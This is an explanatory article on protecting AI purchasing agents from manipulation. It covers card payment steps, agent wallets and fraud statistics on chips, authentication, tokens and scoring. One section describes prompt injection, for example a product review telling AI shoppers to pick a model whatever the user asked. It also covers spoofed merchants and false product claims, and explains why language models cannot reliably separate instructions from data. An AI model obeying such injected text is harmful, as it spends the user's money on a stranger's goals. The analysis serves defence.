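# What payment fraud teaches about protecting AI purchasing agents from manipulation

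## How card payments work and how a purchasing agent can be deceived

A purchasing agent is an AI system that searches for, chooses and pays for goods or services on someone's behalf. It usually runs on a large language model, a program that reads and generates text. Connected software lets the model open web pages, fill in forms and make payments. Because the agent decides what to buy based on what it reads, anyone who can give it text to read can try to influence what it buys and whom it pays.

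The payments industry has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Computers approve most card payments without human review, and criminals feed false information to those computers and to cardholders. Card networks, banks and merchants responded with chips, passwords, fraud scores and rules about who pays for losses. They also measured how well many of these defences worked, so payment fraud offers unusually well-documented lessons about a problem that is still new for purchasing agents.

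### Agents in use at the end of 2026

OpenAI introduced its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers on its $100-a-month ChatGPT plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that on December 2 the company opened them to its $20 plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. On November 13, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which Dots use to complete purchases, for US subscribers on the $100 plan. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that it was extended to US subscribers on the $20 plan in December.

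More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Regular use appears much lower. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal company data showing that, some weeks after launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. The two counts may come from different dates, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how many account holders use Muse regularly.

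John Lewis, a British department store chain, announced in September that AI agents accounted for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The News International's *UK retailer John Lewis sees 8-fold rise in AI shopping* (2026) instead gives these percentages as the share of customers who used tools like ChatGPT to search for products. Neither these percentages nor the Muse figures measure purchases, and people who ask an agent to compare kettles may still buy the kettle themselves.

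### One card payment, from checkout to chargeback

Suppose someone buys a $40 kettle from an online shop with a credit card. This is a card-not-present payment, made without the physical card. It involves three parties besides the buyer and the merchant. The issuer is the bank that gave the buyer the card. The acquirer is the bank or processor that takes card payments for the merchant. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the issuer and the acquirer.

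Two checks happened long before the kettle purchase. The issuer confirmed the buyer's identity when it opened the account. The acquirer looked into the merchant's business before agreeing to process its payments, because an acquirer can be left with the loss if a merchant takes money and disappears.

1. **The buyer** looks at the shop and decides whether it seems genuine, whether the price makes sense and whether this is the right kettle. Payment diagrams tend to leave this step out, but it is a fraud check, and for some frauds it is the main one.
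2. **The merchant** collects the card number, expiry date, security code and billing address. Its own software, or a specialist firm's, then scores the order. Typical evidence includes the device and network address, the buyer's earlier orders, a mismatch between billing and delivery addresses, and how quickly someone filled in the form. The merchant may also ask the issuer to authenticate the buyer, for example through a banking app. In Europe, strong customer authentication is the rule that many electronic payments need two independent proofs of the payer's identity.
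3. **The acquirer** turns the order into an authorisation request, adds the merchant's identifier and type of business, and sends it to the network.
4. **The network** uses the leading digits of the card number to route the request to the right issuer, and may attach a risk score of its own.
5. **The issuer** confirms that the account is open, that nobody has reported the card stolen, that the security code is correct and that enough credit remains. It also compares the purchase with the cardholder's past spending. Then it approves or declines, usually within a few seconds.

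Approval reserves the $40 without moving it. Once the merchant ships the kettle, it sends the final amount through the acquirer, and the network works out what each bank owes the others. The issuer pays, the acquirer credits the merchant after fees, and the charge appears on the buyer's statement. During this stage, called settlement, the banks reconcile amounts and records but do little to detect deception.

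The buyer can complain to the issuer if the kettle never arrives or if they do not recognise the charge. A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment after a dispute like this. The issuer files the claim under a reason, such as "goods not received" or "cardholder did not authorise", and the network takes the money back from the acquirer, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can answer with evidence, such as a delivery record or a log showing that the buyer passed authentication. If the two sides still disagree, the network can decide the dispute.

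In this sequence, only the buyer knows what the buyer wanted. The authorisation request contains a card, an amount and a merchant. It does not normally list the goods, and it has no field for the reason for buying them. The issuer can therefore judge whether a payment looks like the cardholder's, but not whether the purchase matches what the cardholder intended. This matters less with a human buyer, because the person who decided what to buy is also the one at the checkout.

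### The same kettle, bought by an agent

Now the buyer asks an agent to find and order the kettle. The messages between the banks can stay the same, but the evidence behind several checks now means something different.

| Check | What it normally relies on | With an agent as the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's look at the shop | A person notices an odd web address or an absurd price | Lost, unless the user also visits the shop |
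| Merchant's order screening | Human browsing and typing on a familiar device | Lost or misleading, since automation is a common sign of fraud |
| Login to a shop account | The customer knows the password | Weakened where the agent can sign in |
| Card number and security code | The payer probably holds the card | Weakened, since the agent needs only the digits |
| Authentication by the issuer | The cardholder responds in person | Kept if the user responds, weakened if the agent can read the code |
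| Issuer's comparison with past spending | Familiar amounts, merchants, devices and places | Partly kept: amounts and merchants still carry information |
| Acquirer's vetting of the merchant | The merchant's identity and record | Unchanged |
| Chargeback claim | The cardholder knows whether they made the purchase | Blurred, since the user may have approved the agent without seeing the purchase |

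The login row already applies to a product on sale. Ortiz reports that Dots can sign in to websites with a password manager, so a successful login no longer shows that the customer is at the keyboard.

The immediate effect of these changes is to make some honest purchases harder. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, reports OpenAI's warning that some websites may block agents unintentionally and that fraud systems may flag legitimate orders. Retailers spent years tuning their defences to stop automated checkout, and they now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, notes that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents altogether.

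In guidance that Pogorelec summarises, OpenAI asks merchants to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots. A valid signature identifies the company whose agent is making the request, which replaces some of the evidence that human typing used to supply. But the shop cannot tell from the signature whether someone misled the agent earlier and it is now carrying out a stranger's instructions.

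### Typing in a card number, or paying by protocol

An agent can pay much as a person does, by entering the user's card number into a web form. This works at almost any online shop and requires nothing new from the merchant, but the number passes through the agent's software and ends up with whoever runs the website. In a warning covered by Reuters, a group of six banks including NatWest, ING and Bank of America listed this practice as a risk, along with agents that steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections.

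Banks have not agreed on a response. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card numbers that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Bank of America and Capital One belong to the group that issued the warning.

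A payment token removes part of the danger by replacing the card number with a substitute that works only in a set context, such as one merchant or device. Pogorelec explains that ChatGPT Wallet works this way. The user registers a card once. Before each purchase, the user sees the order, its price and the card to be charged, and confirms with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The card network then issues a token with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to the real card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that both hides card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. Existing protections for eligible disputes still apply.

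The token still goes through an ordinary checkout, so the merchant's software treats it like any other card number. The payments company Stripe gets a similar result with a one-time virtual card. According to PYMNTS, however, merchants told reporters that this card counts as commercial and costs them more to accept.

Dedicated payment protocols replace the web form with structured messages between the agent and the seller. In x402, a protocol started by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, the agent requests something from a server, which replies with the web's "402 Payment Required" code and machine-readable payment instructions. The agent then pays and repeats the request. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain firm Tempo, builds on this pattern and adds a receipt. In *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged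 it the most mature of the protocols they examined as of early 2026. Several others were still drafts or had little use.

For fraud control, a protocol can add information that a card form has no field for, such as the agent's identity, a spending limit, or a signed record of what the user has allowed, known as a mandate. The six banks want more of this information, including an auditable record of what the customer requested, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). The issuer could compare the purchase with this record, provided that it states the user's wishes and not merely the agent's account of them.

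How much a deceived agent can spend also depends on how often a person has to agree. Mao and colleagues describe four levels of autonomy:

- At level 0 the agent only advises, and people take every action.
- At level 1 it executes types of transaction that people have approved beforehand, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions.
- At level 2 it acts across a broad range of transactions under set policies, with periodic human review.
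- At level 3 people set goals and constraints and do not oversee individual transactions.

Wallet requires a person to approve every purchase on a screen, which places it near the bottom of this scale. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Even with this check, some errors are easier to catch than others. A user will probably notice a toaster in place of a kettle, or a total of $400, but a counterfeit shop offering the right kettle at the right price is much harder to spot for someone who has never seen the website.

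### Three ways to deceive an agent

**Prompt injection** is text or images that an agent reads as data but obeys as instructions. It is indirect when the agent comes across it in content such as a product page or a review while doing its job. For example, a customer review of a kettle might tell AI shoppers to pick that model whatever the user asked for. A human reader would find this strange and move on, but an agent that obeys it pursues the reviewer's goal instead of the user's.

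**A spoofed merchant** is a seller that impersonates a real business or exists only to take money or payment details. For example, a website might copy the name and logo of a well-known kitchen shop, use an address one letter away from the real one, and never ship anything. The page misleads the purchasing agent about who receives the money, but it need not contain any hidden instruction. Its product descriptions may even be accurate, since the fraudster can copy them from the real shop.

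**Social engineering by a false but plausible claim** misleads the agent about the facts. Suppose the user asks for a particular water filter, and a seller's page falsely states that the manufacturer has discontinued it and that a more expensive filter is the official replacement. An agent that believes this will buy the more expensive filter while trying to do what the user wanted.

A fraudster can combine these deceptions, for instance by using an injected instruction to lead the agent to a spoofed shop, but each calls for a different defence. If software could find and delete every hidden instruction on the web, it would stop the reviewer's trick but not the water filter seller's, because the seller's sentence looks like ordinary product information. To reject that sentence, the agent needs outside evidence, such as the manufacturer's catalogue. To detect the counterfeit kitchen shop,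 it needs evidence about the business behind the web address. In card payments, the acquirer's vetting already provides some of this evidence, but the shop's visitors do not see the results.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The natural remedy for prompt injection would be to mark which text is an instruction and which is only information. Conventional software can enforce this separation strictly. When a well-written program looks up a customer by name, it sends the database a fixed query with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database works out the structure of the query before it handles the name, so it does not run any commands the name contains. This guarantee covers every possible input because it does not depend on what the input contains.

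A language model has no separate channel of this sort. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the kettle page all enter as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words, unrelated to payment tokens). For a sequence x₁, …, xₙ, the model computes the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), and it produces its answer or next action by repeating that calculation. Every token in the sequence can affect the result, including those a stranger wrote.

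Developers try to separate the user's request from other text by placing markers around text from different sources and training models to give the request priority over anything on a web page. This helps, but the markers are part of the same sequence as the text, and the priority is only a tendency learned from examples, with no rule to enforce it. Training can make a model less likely to obey a hostile sentence, and experiments measure by how much. It doesn't guarantee that the model will resist a sentence unlike those in the training examples, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings.

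Even with better markers, a shopping agent could not complete an order if it ignored every instruction on a product page. Honest pages are full of instructions it should follow, such as to choose a size, enter a postcode or apply a discount code before paying. The agent has to judge from their meaning which ones serve the user's purpose, and a clever lie can mislead that judgement. Mao and colleagues point out that researchers were designing secure payment schemes for software agents long before language models. They see the novelty in combining autonomous payment with open-ended reasoning, untrusted tools and attacks written in everyday language.

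### Unauthorised fraud and authorised scams

There are two kinds of payment fraud. In unauthorised fraud, someone makes a payment without the account holder's approval, for example by using a stolen card number. In an authorised scam, someone deceives the holder into approving the payment, for example by persuading them to transfer a deposit to a landlord who does not exist.

Most of the checks in the kettle purchase are aimed at unauthorised fraud. The security code, the banking app and the comparison of devices help establish that the payer is the account holder. In a scam, the account holder makes the payment, so it correctly passes all of those checks.

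A purchase by a deceived agent with valid permission looks much the same. Suppose the user asks for a kettle under $50, the agent finds one for $40 at the counterfeit kitchen shop, and the user approves the purchase with a fingerprint. The token is valid, the fingerprint is genuine and the price is within the limit. Asking the user for stronger proof of identity would not prevent the fraud, because only the shop's identity is false.

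The resemblance is limited because in an ordinary scam one person both hears the lie and approves the payment. With an agent, the agent takes in the false information and the user, who may never have seen it, supplies the permission. This separation is greatest when the agent has standing permission to spend. If an injected instruction leads such an agent to buy a gift card that nobody wanted, the user can truthfully say that they authorised the agent and that they never approved the purchase. Banks built their categories for human payers, and those categories do not settle which statement should decide a dispute over the loss. The banks' report, as quoted by Reuters, found customers "not sure whether they will be protected".

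One deception can also lead to both kinds of fraud. If the agent types the user's real card number into the counterfeit shop, the user loses $40 on a kettle that will never come, and the thieves can then use the number elsewhere without any approval. A payment token that works for only one merchant prevents the later thefts but not the loss of the $40, which the user can then hope to recover only through a chargeback.

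## Fraud figures before and after chips, authentication and tokens

The payments industry introduced chip cards, online authentication and payment tokens to make stolen payment details harder to use. Purchasing agents get these defences when they pay by card. Fraud figures from before and after each one give some evidence of how criminals respond when one method of fraud is blocked.

The total value of fraud rises when people spend more, even if each payment is as safe as before. Analysts therefore also divide the value of fraud by the value of all payments, and often give the result in basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of one per cent, or one cent of fraud per $100 spent.

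Organisations also count fraud differently. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, counts each defrauded card as a case and includes money that banks later recover. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018), based on surveys of US banks and card networks, leaves out attempts that a bank refused. Fraud levels in different countries are therefore only roughly comparable, and changes within one series are usually a better guide.

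### How a chip stops card copying

The magnetic stripe on a card holds the same data for every purchase. Criminals can copy the data with a small device hidden in a card reader and write it onto a blank card. Copying the data this way is known as skimming. The fake card sends the same data as the real one, so neither the terminal nor the issuer can tell them apart.

A chip contains a secret key that it uses in calculations but never reveals. During a purchase, the terminal sends the chip the payment details, including the amount and a fresh random number. The chip uses the key to calculate a one-time code from these details and a running count of its transactions. The issuer holds a matching key, repeats the calculation and checks that the codes agree. A thief who records the exchange has a code for a payment that has already happened, and cannot calculate the next one. Researchers later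 found flaws in how some banks and terminals carried out these steps, but copying what a card sends was no longer enough to clone it.

The code shows that the card is genuine but not who is holding it. Many countries therefore paired the chip with a PIN, but the United States mostly did not, as Fumiko Hayashi (2025) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City explains in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*. American credit cards relied on a signature, and the card networks dropped that requirement in 2018.

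### Chips in American shops

In some countries the move to chips began in the 2000s, often because governments required or promoted it. In the United States the card networks led the change with a liability shift. They announced in 2011 and 2012 that from October 1, 2015, a merchant without a chip terminal would pay for fraud committed there with a chip card. Until then the issuer had paid, and it still did if both sides had adopted chips or neither had. Fuel stations got several more years. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, note that the networks enforced the rule through chargebacks. (EMV, short for Europay, Mastercard and Visa, is the technical standard for chip cards.)

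Payments using both a chip card and a chip terminal rose slowly, from less than 5% of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards. Many observers expected counterfeiting to collapse. The trade magazine Digital Transactions quoted one analyst who foresaw a "precipitous drop" in 2017.

The longest US fraud series covers debit cards, which run over two kinds of network. Dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, send one message to approve a payment and another to settle it, and traditionally used signatures. Single-message networks, such as STAR and NYCE, grew out of cash machines and traditionally use PINs. Hayashi calculated fraud rates for both from Federal Reserve data, and *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) extended them to 2023.

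| US debit card fraud, in basis points of in-person spending | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, dual-message networks | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Counterfeit cards, single-message networks | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Lost or stolen cards, dual-message networks | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

On the dual-message networks, counterfeit fraud fell to 6.6 basis points in 2017 but had returned to its starting level by 2021, even though most in-person payments by then used chips. In Australia and France, the counterfeit rate in 2021 was around 0.1 basis points.

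Hayashi attributes this partly to the magnetic stripe that American cards still carried. Criminals skim the stripe, write the data onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and use that card in a shop. If the terminal cannot read the chip, it may fall back on the stripe. The lack of a PIN may explain why fraud with lost and stolen cards roughly tripled, since a thief with the genuine card has a working chip and needs no PIN.

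Chips may still have helped on the dual-message networks, since counterfeiting might have kept rising without them. Card fraud was already growing before the shift. In the Federal Reserve's survey of banks, the fraud rate for card payments and cash withdrawals rose from 7.99 basis points in 2012 to 10.80 in 2015. But the contrast with Australia and France suggests that chips gave much less protection while the magnetic stripe still worked. A purchasing agent that pays with a token at one shop and types in the card number at the next would leave a similar gap.

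### Chips in Britain

British losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, less than 1% of all card fraud. UK Finance says the decline began in 2008 and credits the adoption of chips, first in Britain and then in other countries. Adoption abroad mattered because criminals typically used copies of British cards in countries where terminals still read the stripe.

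The report's annual figures begin in 2016, well after British shops had converted to chip cards, so they show only the end of the decline. They are still useful for checking whether counterfeiters simply moved online.

### Whether the fraud moved online

Fraud displacement is the movement of fraud from a newly secured channel to a less protected one. In the usual account of chip cards, counterfeiters who could no longer copy cards began using stolen card numbers on websites, where the chip is not used. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025) supports this account, reporting that the card-not-present fraud rate rose significantly in many countries during the 2000s, immediately after they adopted chips. Online shopping was also growing and its defences were new, so chips were probably not the only cause.

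British losses from both counterfeit and card-not-present fraud fell between 2016 and 2025, which does not fit a simple shift from one fraud to the other. Counterfeit losses fell by £32 million, and card-not-present losses fell from £432.3 million to £423.5 million. Card-not-present losses varied widely in between. In 2018 they rose by £98 million while counterfeit losses fell by only £8 million, so former counterfeiters cannot account for much of that rise.

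The British series also gives different impressions depending on the measure:

- **In money**, total card fraud barely changed, from £618.1 million in 2016 to £594.9 million in 2025.
- **As a share of spending**, it fell by about a third, from 8.4 to 5.7 basis points.
- **By number of cases**, it doubled, from 1.8 million to 3.8 million.

Most of the extra cases were card-not-present fraud. Criminals defrauded many more cards this way but took less from each, so the average loss fell from £300 to £132.

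### When counterfeit fraud halves and the total stays the same

An invented example shows why totals alone cannot settle how much fraud moved. Suppose a country introduces chips, and its figures change as follows.

| | Before chips | After chips |
|---|---|---|
| In-store spending | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| Counterfeit fraud | $80 million | $40 million |
| Other in-store fraud | $20 million | $20 million |
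| Online spending | $20 billion | $25 billion |
| Online fraud | $40 million | $80 million |
| **Total fraud** | **$140 million** | **$140 million** |
| **Total as a share of spending** | **14.0 basis points** | **13.3 basis points** |

Counterfeit fraud has halved, falling by $40 million, but online fraud has risen by the same amount. Chips have nothing to do with $10 million of that rise, which is what the extra $5 billion of online spending would have added at the old online fraud rate of 20 basis points. The other $30 million comes from the rate rising to 32 basis points.

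Suppose all of this $30 million came from counterfeiters who switched to online fraud. Without chips, they would have kept copying cards, online fraud would have been $50 million, and the total would have been $150 million, so the chips saved $10 million. Suppose instead that the online rate rose for an unrelated reason, such as a large theft of card numbers. The total without chips would then have been $180 million, so the chips saved the full $40 million. The published figures would be the same in both cases.

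Something similar happened in the United States between 2015 and 2016, when chip payments grew from 3.2% to 26.4% of in-person card spending. The Federal Reserve's survey of card networks found that in-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The overall fraud rate fell only slightly, from 13.55 to 13.46 basis points.

The remote fraud rate rose from 15.45 to 18.71 basis points, according to slides on the survey from the Federal Reserve (2018). The amounts and rates imply that remote spending grew by about 11%. That growth explains roughly $0.4 billion of the increase in remote fraud, and the higher rate explains the other $0.8 billion. In-person fraud fell by almost exactly that $0.8 billion. The match could mean that all of the lost in-person fraud moved to remote payments, or it could be a coincidence in a year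 when remote fraud was rising anyway.

The debit card series points towards the second explanation. On dual-message networks, the card-not-present fraud rate rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before the liability shift could have had much effect. It rose by less than 2 basis points over the next two years, whereas the increase should have sped up if many counterfeiters had moved online. Hayashi suggests that they had little reason to move while the magnetic stripe still worked, and that American merchants already had fairly good tools against online fraud. The series excludes credit cards, whose overall fraud rate rose slightly between 2015 and 2016 while the debit rate fell, so more credit card fraud may have moved online.

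A comparison between countries fits this reading. *Payment Card Fraud Rates in the United States Relative to Other Countries* (Hayashi, 2019) found that after chip cards were introduced, the United States had a much higher in-person fraud rate than Australia, France and the UK, but a lower remote fraud rate than Australia and France. This pattern would appear if criminals switched to remote fraud only where chips made in-person fraud difficult. Hayashi acknowledges that differences in what people buy and how merchants screen orders could also contribute.

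Later changes are even harder to connect with chips. The card-not-present fraud rate on single-message networks rose by more than 10 basis points between 2021 and 2023. But in 2022 the Federal Reserve changed its rules to stop issuers from keeping online payments off these networks, so the mix of payments may have changed as well as criminals' behaviour. These networks also handled only 5% of card-not-present debit spending in 2023.

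None of these card fraud series would show criminals switching to authorised scams, in which they trick people into making payments. UK Finance has comparable figures for those scams only from 2020. In the older statistics, such a switch would look like a success for card security.

### 3-D Secure and strong customer authentication

The card networks developed 3-D Secure to authenticate the buyer in an online purchase. "3-D" stands for three domains, which are the issuer's side, the merchant and acquirer's side, and the system that connects them. When the buyer presses "pay", the merchant's software sends the issuer details of the order and the device. The issuer may accept the buyer based on these details, or ask for a one-time password, a PIN or a fingerprint. The issuer then returns a result, which the merchant attaches to the authorisation request.

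Merchants have a financial reason to use 3-D Secure. In the United States, they generally pay for card-not-present fraud, but the card issuer pays if the fraudulent payment passed 3-D Secure. Even so, Hayashi describes American adoption as narrow compared with Australia, the UK and the European Union. The extra step can annoy honest customers, and a merchant that loses sales because of it may prefer to accept some fraud.

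European law took much of this choice away. Strong customer authentication requires two proofs from different categories: something the payer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). Bird & Bird's *PSD2*, a law firm's note on the rules in Italy, gives the original deadline as September 14, 2019. Many firms were not ready. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank regulators in the EU, then recommended December 31, 2020 as the common deadline for online card payments, according to a later Bird & Bird note.

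For remote payments, the rule also requires dynamic linking, which means the authentication code must be specific to the amount and the payee. If the buyer of the $40 kettle approves that purchase, a criminal who intercepts the code cannot use it for a $400 television at another shop. Dynamic linking does not check whether the payee is honest, and criminals can still trick customers into giving them a code for a purchase the criminals have set up.

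Dynamic linking is a useful model for agents because it ties approval to a particular purchase instead of only proving the user's identity. An injected instruction that changed the amount or payee after the user approved would invalidate the authentication code. Dynamic linking would not help if the agent had chosen the wrong shop before asking for approval.

### Authenticated and exempt payments in Europe

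Fraud declined in some countries around the time these rules arrived. British card-not-present losses fell from £470.2 million in 2019 to £360.5 million in 2023. In France, the card-not-present fraud rate remained above 20 basis points until 2020, but it had been falling since the mid-2010s. Authentication was not the only cause of the decline in France and Australia. Hayashi lists several measures that contributed, including payment tokens and machine-learning fraud scores. British card-not-present losses have risen again since 2023, and the number of cases reached a record in 2025.

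The most detailed European evidence compares payments made with and without strong authentication in the same period. It comes from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, which covers the EU, Iceland and Norway from 2022 to 2024 and has no figures from before the deadline. In 2024, fraudulent card payments came to €1.3 billion, or 3.3 basis points of card spending. Remote payments made up about 28% of card spending and 83% of card fraud.

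Within the area, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the merchant's bank was outside the area, where the law may not require authentication, the unauthenticated rate was three times the authenticated rate by value and four times by number of payments. Card payments to merchants outside the area had about seventeen times the fraud rate of domestic ones. Some of that gap may exist because fraud moved to places with weaker rules. Cross-border payments also tend to be riskier for other reasons, including weaker enforcement against cybercrime in some countries.

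Both groups mix online payments with payments in shops, so the twofold difference does not measure the effect of authentication on online fraud. The unauthenticated group includes an enormous number of contactless purchases, which have very little fraud and lower the group's average.

*The security of retail payment instruments* (Cologgi, 2023) estimates that strong authentication cut the risk of fraud by 60% for remote card payments and by 80% for electronic money, such as balances held in a prepaid account. The study analysed remote payments separately, applying a statistical model to Bank of Italy data that followed more than 500 payment providers over time. The providers reported every six months from late 2019 to the end of 2021, a period that includes the months when Italian firms were still adopting strong authentication. The estimates cover only Italy, and authentication was not assigned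 at random, so riskier payments may still have been treated differently from safer ones.

Bank transfers show how misleading such selection can be. In the joint European report, transfers with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without it, probably because banks authenticate the transfers that attract criminals and exempt very safe ones, such as a transfer between two accounts belonging to the same person. Companies' own secure systems can also qualify for an exemption. For the same reason, Cologgi treats Italian transfers with and without strong authentication as not really comparable.

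For remote card payments, the rate depended heavily on why nobody authenticated the payer:

| Reason for no strong authentication | Fraud rate, second half of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Payee on the payer's trusted list | 2 basis points |
| Secure corporate payment system | 2 basis points |
| Low risk according to the provider's analysis | 8 basis points |
| Low value | 11 basis points |
| Charge started by the merchant under an earlier agreement | 12 basis points |
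| Recurring payment | 13 basis points |
| Other reasons | 16 basis points |

The EBA and ECB point out that most of these rates are higher than the 3.3 basis points for all card payments. Payments in shops dominate that average, so the 9.1 basis points for all remote card payments in 2024 is a fairer comparison. Payments that providers had analysed and judged low-risk had about the same fraud rate as remote card payments overall. The analysis may have been poor at finding safe payments, or criminals may have learned which purchases would pass without a check. In Italy, by contrast, Cologgi found that exempted transactions were relatively safe from 2019 to 2021.

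Charges started by the merchant are the closest match for an agent with standing permission to spend, because the customer authenticates once, when agreeing to the arrangement, and takes no part in the individual charges. The fraud rate for these charges was somewhat above the average for remote payments. Subscriptions and delayed charges differ from open-ended shopping, so this rate is weak evidence of how often agents will be defrauded, but it does not support the idea that one strong check at the start protects every later payment.

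The direction and size of a yearly change can depend on the definition used. The joint report puts the value of fraudulent card payments in 2024 at 4% more than in 2023. The accompanying press release from the EBA (2025) gives a 29% increase in card losses, meaning the losses that customers and payment providers reported.

### Payment tokens

When a shop wants to store a customer's card, it can ask the card network for a payment token in place of the card number. The network keeps a protected record that links the token to the real card and to that shop. At each purchase, the network checks that the request comes from the right place. If the request passes, the network replaces the token with the real number and sends the request to the issuer. Many tokens also need a fresh one-time code for each payment, like the code from a chip.

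Suppose criminals steal 100,000 stored credentials from the shop's database. If these are card numbers, the criminals can try them at every other online shop or sell them. If they are tokens tied to the shop, a payment attempt elsewhere fails. The criminals could still try to place orders through the shop itself, but the network can cancel the tokens without any customer needing a new card. Tokens therefore make a successful break-in less profitable.

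Restricting a token's use protects differently from authentication, and it is particularly useful for agents because it does not depend on anyone noticing a deception. But the restriction works only if the right person obtained the token. UK Finance reports that criminals persuade victims to disclose one-time passwords and use them to register the victims' cards in digital wallets, which gives the criminals a valid token.

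The evidence on how much tokens reduce fraud is weaker than the evidence for chips or strong authentication. Merchants and wallet companies adopted tokens gradually and mostly by choice, so there is no single date for comparing fraud before and after. Card networks publish estimates that tokens reduce online fraud, but they also promote the service to merchants. A simple comparison between payments with and without tokens would favour tokens if the merchants that adopted them were already better at stopping fraud. Customers paying with digital wallets also often unlock the phone with a fingerprint or face scan first, and that check may account for more of the fall in fraud than the token does.

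To isolate the effect of tokens, a card network could take regular customers of the same shops, replace the stored card numbers of a random half with tokens, and leave the other checks unchanged. It would need to count fraud on all these customers' cards everywhere, because most of the benefit should appear at other shops, where criminals would have tried to use any stolen numbers.

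## Fraud scoring, and when several defences add up

A payment that gets past chips, authentication and tokens still receives a fraud score, an estimate of how likely it is to be fraudulent. Software calculates the score by comparing the payment with earlier ones known to be honest or fraudulent. The comparison covers more than the payer's identity, so it could in principle catch an agent that has valid permission to spend but is about to pay the wrong merchant.

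### How a payment gets its score

When a payment request reaches the card network, Mastercard's models must decide in under 50 milliseconds, according to VentureBeat's *Mastercard vs. Fraud* (2026). That is too little time to study the cardholder's history from scratch, so scoring software typically keeps a running profile of each card's usual amounts, types of shop and gaps between payments.

The software turns the request into a list of numbers called features. One might be the $40 divided by the cardholder's average purchase, and another the number of times this card has been used at this shop. The merchant's software can add features from the device and the checkout form. A simple model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of fraud. More complex models also learn from combinations of features. A large order, a new device and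 a new delivery address may each look harmless alone but alarming together.

Separate counters limit repeated attempts on one card, from one device or at one shop. They matter because even a weak attack works eventually if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of five attempts cuts that to about 5%.

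The issuer then needs a threshold above which it refuses the payment. Let p be the probability of fraud, L the loss if a fraudulent payment goes through, and C the cost of refusing an honest one. The issuer should refuse when pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + L). If the loss on the kettle is $40 and refusing an honest payment costs $10, the issuer should refuse when the probability of fraud is above 20%. For scores just below the threshold, it can ask the cardholder to confirm.

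The model learns from labels, which mark past payments as honest or fraudulent. Many labels come from chargebacks, which may arrive weeks after the payment, once the cardholder has read a statement or given up waiting for a parcel. Until then, a new kind of fraud looks like honest payments. Some labels are also wrong, since customers overlook small frauds and sometimes dispute purchases they made. A refused payment never produces a chargeback, so the issuer may not find out whether it was right to refuse.

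### From neural networks to large tabular models

By the early 1990s, banks were using neural networks, which learn their weights from past examples. American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* describes a system at Mellon Bank that raised the number of frauds found from about one a week to four a day. The bank expected its fraud losses to fall by 40% in 1993. Another bank, Colonial National, installed a system called Falcon and cut its losses by as much as 50% on counterfeit cards and cards that never reached their owners.

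These results came from real payments, so they are more persuasive than a laboratory test. But the banks compared their own losses before and after, without a control group, so other changes may have contributed. Mellon's improvement also partly reflects how little fraud it had caught before.

The method soon handled large volumes. SIENA's *Fraud detection in credit card transactions*, a European case study, covers a company that processed between 500,000 and 1,000,000 operations a day on Visa cards from Spanish banks. In a later thesis on card fraud, Jurgovsky found that features summarising a customer's sequence of payments were more useful than those summarising a merchant's.

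Current systems use larger models and more data. Visa introduced a deep-learning score for card-not-present payments in 2024, and Finextra's *Visa launches AI powered fraud prevention tools* reports Visa's estimate that it helped block $40 billion of fraud in the previous year. That total depends on how much fraud criminals attempted as well as how good the defences were. Mastercard has since announced a "large tabular model", which learns from tables of payments instead of text. EMARKETER's *Mastercard debuts bespoke genAI model for fraud prevention* reports that the company will train it on billions of anonymised payments.

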